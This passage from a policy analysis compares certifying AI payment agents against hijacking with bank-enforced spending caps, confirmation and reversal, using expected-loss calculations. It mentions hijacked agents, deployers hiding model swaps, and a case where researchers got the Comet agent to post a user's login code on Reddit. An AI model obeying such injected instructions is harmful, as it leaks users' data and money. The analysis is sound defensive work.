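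The $4,000 ceiling comes from comparing the cost of confirming a payment with the expected loss from skipping confirmation. In the earlier illustration, one request in a thousand followed an attack, and confirmation cost $0.20 and caught nine in ten hijacked payments. For an agent at the 5 percent limit, skipping confirmation on a $4,000 payment adds 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 4,000 = $0.18 in expected losses. Above about $4,400, confirming is cheaper.

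Suppose the bookkeeper's agent passes on 1 March with six successes. On 20 March it pays a $3,000 invoice without asking her. On 5 April the deployer switches to a cheaper model, so the certificate expires and the agent needs her approval to pay the next $3,000 invoice. If the deployer hides the switch, the bank won't know unless it also requires hardware attestation.

Neither an AIUC-1 certificate nor CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 would satisfy the rule, because the certificate doesn't include a success rate and CAISI's result is for a plain scaffold. The ban on issuers that insure the agent would also exclude AIUC for many of its customers. A bank persuaded by the founders' argument about incentives could drop the ban if AIUC showed that it carried a substantial share of the losses.

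If attacks became ten times as common, the same reasoning would require their true success rate to be below about 0.6 percent for a $4,000 payment. Even 300 trials with no successes could not establish that, so the bank would do better to keep the test and lower the payment ceiling to about $400.

### Limiting the request instead

The last row of the rule suggests a simpler policy, in which the bank would ignore documentation and apply spending caps, confirmation and reversal to every agent.

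A deployer cannot forge a cap that the bank enforces, and the cap works the same whether an attacker hijacked the agent, the agent misread the amount or the deployer swapped the model. It also does not need other parties to adopt it. Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas systems that let a person intervene or undo an agent's actions help immediately, even if few adopt them.

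Companies seem to want such controls for their own agents. In a survey of 370 executives reported in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), 80.2 percent rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and their survey did not test whether such blocking works.

For the payments in the example, documentation adds little to these limits. Suppose a tested agent has a true hijacking rate of 2 percent. Letting it make a $4,000 payment without confirmation saves $0.20 and adds about $0.07 in expected losses, a gain of about $0.13. If the deployer has to repeat a $2,000 test every quarter, it needs roughly 15,600 such payments a quarter to recover the cost. A large deployer could make that many, but a small deployer or someone running her own agent could not.

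The comparison changes if people stop reading what they approve. If the bookkeeper catches only three in ten hijacked payments, an agent that falls for 60 percent of attacks costs the bank $1.68 in expected losses on each $4,000 payment, plus $0.20 for the confirmation, while the payment is worth only $0.50 to the bank. Evidence about the agent would prevent a loss that confirmation does not. So would a $500 cap, which would reduce the expected loss to $0.30 even without confirmation, but customers would have to pay larger invoices some other way.

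There is often only a short time in which to reverse an action. A bank can hold a payment to a new account for a day to give the customer time to notice, but once the money has gone, the thief may move it on within minutes. A code host can undo a harmful change much more easily before anyone installs it.

Limits on an agent protect least against leaks. When Brave's researchers got Comet to post a user's login code on Reddit, a spending cap would not have helped because no payment took place, and the disclosure could not be undone. A bank can reduce this risk by restricting what agents may read, but an agent that does the bookkeeping has to read statements. Evidence that an agent resists hijacking may therefore matter more for access to account data than for small payments, although payments are the more obvious place to ask for it.

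A bank starting from nothing should set the caps first, because it can do so without waiting for a testing laboratory and will need them anyway for every agent without a certificate.
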